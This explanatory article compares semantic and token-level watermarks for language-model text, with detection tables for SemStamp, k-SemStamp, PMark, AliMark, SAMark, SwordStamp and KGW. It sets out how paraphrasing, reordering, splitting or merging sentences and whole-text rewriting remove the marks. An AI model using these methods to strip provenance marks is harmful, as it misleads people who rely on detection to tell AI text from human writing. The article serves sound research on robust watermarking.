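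Perplexity can be a misleading measure of text quality. The experimental variant in the last row, which also picks the candidate furthest inside a valid region, has the lowest perplexity of all the configurations that Diaa and colleagues tested, but also the lowest fidelity and the most repetition.

Diaa and colleagues give no repetition rates for unmarked text, so it isn't clear how much of SemStamp's repetition comes from the watermark. PMark had lower rates with the same model, which suggests that SemStamp's watermark causes some of the repetition. But repetition depends on length, and the target length was 12 sentences for the PMark texts and 256 tokens for the SemStamp texts.

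Sun and colleagues try to reduce the distortion by accepting more sentences. Their redesign, HammingMark, replaces the fixed valid regions with a rule that leaves many acceptable sentences at each step. In every setting they tested, the marked text's perplexity stayed within 0.30 of the unmarked text's. This is encouraging, but perplexity has the same limitations here.

### PMark's alternative

PMark avoids the problem of unequal regions by drawing new boundaries for every sentence. In the main experiments, Huo and colleagues had it work like this:

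1. The model writes 64 candidates for the next sentence.
2. The software measures the cosine similarity between each candidate's embedding and a secret direction, and splits the candidates at the median into two groups of 32.
3. A secret random bit decides which group to keep.
4. The software repeats the split with three more directions, each at right angles to the others, which leaves 16, then 8, then 4 candidates.
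5. It picks one of the last four at random.

Each split divides the candidates into two equal groups, so each of the original 64 has a 1 in 64 chance of selection, averaged over the secret bits. If 70% of the candidates are about one subject, that subject has a 70% chance of being chosen, however unevenly the embeddings are spread. The detector also gets four yes-or-no tests from each sentence instead of one. In Diaa and colleagues' test, PMark's fidelity was statistically indistinguishable from that of unmarked text.

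Generation also takes considerable compute. Huo and colleagues report 316 tokens per sentence for PMark, under a fifth of their SemStamp figure, but that corresponds to about 16 candidates per sentence. The 64 candidates in their main experiments would require about four times as many tokens.

The bigger drawback is that the model has to generate new candidates during detection so that the detector can estimate the medians again. A 12-sentence text requires another 768 sentences. The estimates also depend on the original prompt, which someone checking a text found online is unlikely to have.

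Huo and colleagues offer an offline version that replaces each median with zero. Random directions in the embedding space are nearly at right angles, so the similarities, and usually their median, lie near zero. Using zero lets the detector work without the model or the prompt, but the output no longer matches the model's distribution exactly. With one secret direction, if 60% of the likely sentences score above zero, the watermark shifts up to 10% of the total probability from some sentences to others, compared with 45% for SemStamp's method in the four-region example.

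Even the full version of PMark guarantees an undistorted distribution only for a single response. PMark ties its secret bits to sentence positions, so if someone asks the same question many times, the same bits select the opening sentence of every response. SynthID-Text can avoid this kind of bias by leaving a token unmarked when its context has occurred before. Huo and colleagues consider it an open problem to do the same for sentences without making the mark easier to remove by paraphrasing.

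## Testing whether the mark survives rewriting

Hou and colleagues first tested both schemes against the attack they had designed them to resist, which rewords a text one sentence at a time. For each dataset, they used OPT-1.3B to generate 1,000 marked texts of about 200 tokens. They then paraphrased each sentence separately with two small models, Pegasus and Parrot, and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was also given the preceding sentences. They also ran a "bigram" version of each attack, which chooses from 10 or 25 paraphrases the one that keeps the fewest of the original's adjacent token pairs without changing the meaning too much.

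### The original results

Hou and colleagues report these detection rates on news at 1% false positives:

| Attack | KGW | SemStamp | k-SemStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 93.9% | 98.1% |
| Pegasus | 82.1% | 83.7% | 92.7% |
| Pegasus, bigram | 42.7% | 76.7% | 88.4% |
| Parrot | 31.5% | 56.2% | 78.7% |
| Parrot, bigram | 15.0% | 54.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 33.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-3.5, bigram | 5.9% | 31.3% | 50.2% |

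The bigram rows support the idea behind sentence-level watermarks. When Pegasus does the paraphrasing, choosing paraphrases that break up word pairs roughly halves KGW's detection rate but lowers SemStamp's by only 7 points and k-SemStamp's by 4. Rewording by GPT-3.5 weakens both sentence-level marks much more. SemStamp's detector then misses two texts in three, and k-SemStamp's misses nearly half.

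Both schemes do best against Pegasus, which also supplied the paraphrases used to train their encoders. That training may help, but KGW has no encoder and its performance drops even more steeply from Pegasus to Parrot and GPT-3.5, so those two probably change the text more. The results can't separate the two explanations.

k-SemStamp also did better than SemStamp on book summaries after GPT-3.5, with 65.7% against 45.6%. However, Hou and colleagues had reported 55.0% for SemStamp on the same kind of test in the first paper, and the second paper doesn't explain the lower figure. The advantage there could be anywhere from 11 to 20 points.

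k-SemStamp also depends on knowing what the model will write about. When the researchers marked book summaries using an encoder trained on news, detection after Pegasus dropped from 94.1% to 78.2%, and after Parrot from 86.3% to 65.5%. They call this a minor drop, which seems generous: KGW scored 89.7% on book summaries after Pegasus. A general-purpose chatbot has no single domain to train on.

### Token-level watermarks that hold up better

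Unigram, the token-level scheme with one fixed green list, did about as well as k-SemStamp. On news, its detection rate was 92.2% after rewriting by Pegasus and 82.7% after rewriting by Parrot. On book summaries, it did better than k-SemStamp against both paraphrasers. Hou and colleagues give no Unigram result for rewriting by GPT-3.5.

They discount Unigram because attackers can recover its list. Diaa and colleagues doubt that eight regions are much harder to learn, but they point out another advantage of the semantic schemes. An attacker who has stolen a green list knows which words to replace, but one who has stolen the table of regions still has to find a rewording that moves the sentence to a different region and keeps its meaning.

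Huo and colleagues re-tested the schemes when they introduced PMark, alongside several token-level watermarks, including UPV, which uses trained neural networks to mark and detect text. The results below are for news-like web text written by OPT-1.3B, again at a 1% false positive rate. "Back-translation" means translating the text into Spanish and back.

| Watermark | None | GPT-3.5, by sentence | Back-translation | 30% of words deleted |
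|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 94.6% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| k-SemStamp | 100.0% | 62.9% | 62.4% | 35.2% |
| KGW | 100.0% | 51.4% | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| SynthID-Text | 100.0% | 6.4% | 90.2% | 46.8% |
| UPV | 100.0% | 80.9% | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| PMark | 100.0% | 97.8% | 95.2% | 85.6% |

Here SemStamp beats k-SemStamp when GPT-3.5 does the rewriting, reversing the original result. This is only weak evidence that SemStamp is better, because its result has a standard deviation of 7 points (17 on book summaries), against less than 1 for k-SemStamp, and the two ran on different software. Huo and colleagues also assumed that the detector always finds the same sentence boundaries as the generator, which favours every sentence-level scheme.

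UPV's result shows that a token-level watermark can sometimes survive paraphrasing too. But when the larger Mistral-7B wrote the texts and GPT-3.5 paraphrased them, UPV fell to 34.9%, while KGW scored 54.2%, SemStamp 69.2% and k-SemStamp 43.9%.

SemStamp and k-SemStamp do less well in the last two columns. Deleting words at random garbles a sentence and moves its embedding, and the two methods have only about a dozen sentences to count. KGW has a couple of hundred tests, so it can fail many of them and still be detected. Back-translation also hurts SemStamp and k-SemStamp more than KGW, although repeated translation is one of the ordinary operations that a mark should withstand under the EU's code of practice.

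### Why one moved sentence can cost two hits

A sentence that moves to another region puts two tests in doubt, its own and the next sentence's.

Suppose that every scored sentence in a text was originally a hit, and that each sentence has a 72% chance of keeping its region after paraphrasing. Hou and colleagues measured that share with three planes and no margin. If sentences move independently and land in another region at random, a pair of consecutive sentences has three possible outcomes:

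- Both sentences keep their regions (0.72 × 0.72, or 52% of pairs). The second is still a hit.
- The first keeps its region and the second moves (20%). The valid set is the same, but only one of the seven other regions is valid, so the second is a hit one time in seven.
- The first moves (28%). The detector uses an unrelated valid set, and the second is a hit one time in four.

The overall hit rate is therefore 0.52 + 0.20/7 + 0.28/4, or about 62%. Here is the same calculation for other shares, applied to a text with 12 scored sentences:

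| Sentences that keep their region | Hit rate | Average hits out of 12 | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 10.2 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 71% | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| 72% | 62% | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| 60% | 49% | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 41% | 4.9 | 1.3 |

At a share of 72%, the average score is almost exactly the 1% threshold of 2.84 from Diaa and colleagues' calibration, so the detector would catch only about half of such texts. The margin should raise the share above 72%, which justifies the many extra draws. The table may also explain why results differ so much between paraphrasers, since a drop from 80% to 60% takes the average text from well above the threshold to below it.

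### Reordering, splitting and merging

The paraphrasers described so far all kept the sentences in order and preserved their boundaries, but a chatbot asked to rewrite a page may reorder, merge or split sentences. Hou and colleagues acknowledged that SemStamp is not robust to changes between sentences, and mentioned Dipper, a paraphraser that rewrites whole passages and can reorder their sentences.

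These edits can destroy hits without changing what any sentence means. Take four sentences A, B, C and D, and swap B and C. The detector now tests C after A, B after C, and D after B. The model never chose a sentence to fit any of those pairs, so all three tests are down to chance. Splitting and merging also change the units that the detector embeds. Starting from 12 hits out of 12 and a z-score of 6.0, a single edit has roughly this effect if the new tests succeed only by chance:

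| Edit | Hits lost | Chance-level tests added | New average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring sentences | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Split one sentence in two | 2 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Merge two sentences | 3 | 2 | 4.7 |

A few such edits on top of ordinary rewording are enough to hide the mark. They are also common. In *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 rewrote 500 texts, each as a whole, and changed the number of sentences in most of them.

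In the same paper, whole-text rewriting by GPT-3.5 cut SemStamp's detection rate on book summaries from 91% to 22%, even at 5% false positives. Not all of that drop comes from restructuring, because SemStamp managed only 71% after sentence-by-sentence Pegasus in this setup, far below the 97% that Hou and colleagues reported. Deleting a random 20% of the sentences brought it down to around 50%. *SAMark* adds tests on larger models, including the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, with GPT-4.1-mini as the paraphraser:

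| Source and text | Whole-text rewrite | False positives | SemStamp | k-SemStamp | KGW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, book summaries, OPT-1.3B | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 22.0% | 16.6% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues, book summaries, OPT-1.3B | Dipper | 5% | 26.7% | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| *SAMark*, book summaries, Mistral Small | GPT-4.1-mini | 1% | 49.8% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| *SAMark*, book summaries, Mistral Small | GPT-4.1-mini, told to avoid the original wording | 1% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 34.4% |
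| *SAMark*, web text, Mistral Small | GPT-4.1-mini | 1% | 28.6% | 22.5% | 77.7% |
| *SAMark*, web text, Mistral Small | GPT-4.1-mini, told to avoid the original wording | 1% | 17.2% | 15.5% | 29.0% |

KGW ranges from useless to clearly better than both semantic schemes, possibly because GPT-4.1-mini keeps much of the wording when told only to rewrite the text. KGW's score drops sharply when the prompt asks for different words, but it stays ahead on web text. Even Google's SynthID-Text beat SemStamp on Mistral Small's web text under both prompts, with 44.1% and 25.1%. Semantic watermarks therefore don't always survive whole-text rewriting better than token-level ones.

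A rewrite that removes the mark but ruins the text is of little use to an attacker. Diaa and colleagues therefore counted a removal only if the detector missed the text at a 5% false positive rate and a language model scored the rewrite at least 90% for preserving the content. By that standard, the best sentence-by-sentence paraphraser succeeded on 11.9% of SemStamp texts and 5.2% of k-SemStamp texts. Paraphrasing may not explain all of these successes, since the detectors had missed 6.9% and 2.9% of the texts before any editing. Dipper succeeded on 39.7% and 30.3%. An attack that Diaa and colleagues designed for semantic watermarks succeeded even more often, without access to the secret key.

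### Redesigns and what they cost

Three groups have tried to make the mark less dependent on sentence order and boundaries.

AliMark, Li and colleagues' scheme, ties each sentence to a place in a secret string of bits instead of to the sentence before it. Eight secret directions divide the embedding space, and each gives a sentence a 1 or a 0 depending on which side the sentence falls. The model writes 64 candidates, and the software keeps one whose eight bits best match the next eight in the string. The detector reads the bits from a suspect text and finds the alignment with the string that has the lowest total penalty. A wrong bit adds 1 to the penalty and a missing or extra sentence adds 8, so a deleted sentence no longer disrupts the tests of later sentences. The detector also tries joining each pair of neighbouring sentences and cutting each sentence in half, one change at a time, and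 keeps the best score.

At a 5% false positive rate, Li and colleagues' method detected 66.6% of book summaries after GPT-3.5 rewrote the whole text, three times SemStamp's rate. It needs 64 candidates per sentence to do this, and with 8 the rate falls to 29.6%. The detector also can't undo several sentence splits and merges at once. Every text starts at the beginning of the same secret string, so the method would push the opening sentences of repeated answers to one question towards the same pattern, as PMark does.

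SAMark doesn't depend on sentence order. For each response, it randomly picks one side of each of two secret directions and keeps every sentence on those sides, preferring candidates far from the boundary. The detector has no record of which sides the generator picked, so it uses the ones that the text as a whole leans towards. In its developers' tests, SAMark's detector still caught between 72.9% and 92.6% of watermarked texts, at a 1% false positive rate, after GPT-4.1-mini had rewritten them in full. That was far more than for either SemStamp scheme.

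Diaa and colleagues got much worse results for SAMark on unaltered text, detecting only 45.7% of watermarked texts at 1% false positives and 86.2% at 5%. They blame the detector's guess, because human sentences on one subject also tend to fall on the same side of a given direction. Human texts can therefore score very high, and the threshold for 1% false positives had to rise to 13.5. An example that *SAMark* prints as a successful detection scores 4.56. The texts and models differ, so a different threshold is expected, but a gap this large makes the scheme's false positive rate on new kinds of text a serious concern.

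Diaa and colleagues' own redesigns, SwordStamp and k-SwordStamp, keep the regions of the two original schemes but make three main changes:

- The same two regions are valid throughout the text, so reordering sentences doesn't change the number of hits.
- The software marks units of at most 15 words, cut where the meaning shifts most. After a split or merge, the detector can often find nearly the same cuts again.
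- The model writes 64 candidates for each unit, and the software keeps the one furthest inside a valid region. A rewording then has to move the embedding further to lose the hit.

To limit repetition, the software also prefers a valid region different from that of the preceding unit. The gains are large, and so is the bill:

| | SemStamp | SwordStamp | k-SemStamp | k-SwordStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
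| Removal by Dipper, content preserved | 39.7% | 6.5% | 30.3% | 4.5% |
| Unaltered texts detected at 5% false positives | 93.1% | 94.9% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| Draws per sentence | 8.8 | 103.2 | 4.9 | 107.4 |
| Fidelity | 80.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% | 76.2% |

Most of the protection against Dipper comes from the fixed valid regions. Hou and colleagues criticised the same choice in Unigram, and how much it matters depends on whether attackers can collect enough marked text to learn the regions. The extra sampling is a more certain drawback, since even with batching a server has to generate over a hundred sentences for each one it keeps.

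Each group found its own redesign the most robust overall, and these papers don't directly compare AliMark with SwordStamp. The paraphrasers they tested are also old or small. Huo and colleagues used Pegasus, Parrot and GPT-3.5, Li and colleagues added Dipper, and the strongest model in any of the 2026 tests was GPT-4.1-mini. Diaa and colleagues limited their attacker to weaker models because they argued that someone with a model as good as the provider's could generate unmarked text directly. That argument is fair for someone who needs new text, but less so for someone who already has a marked text and can paste it into a current chatbot.
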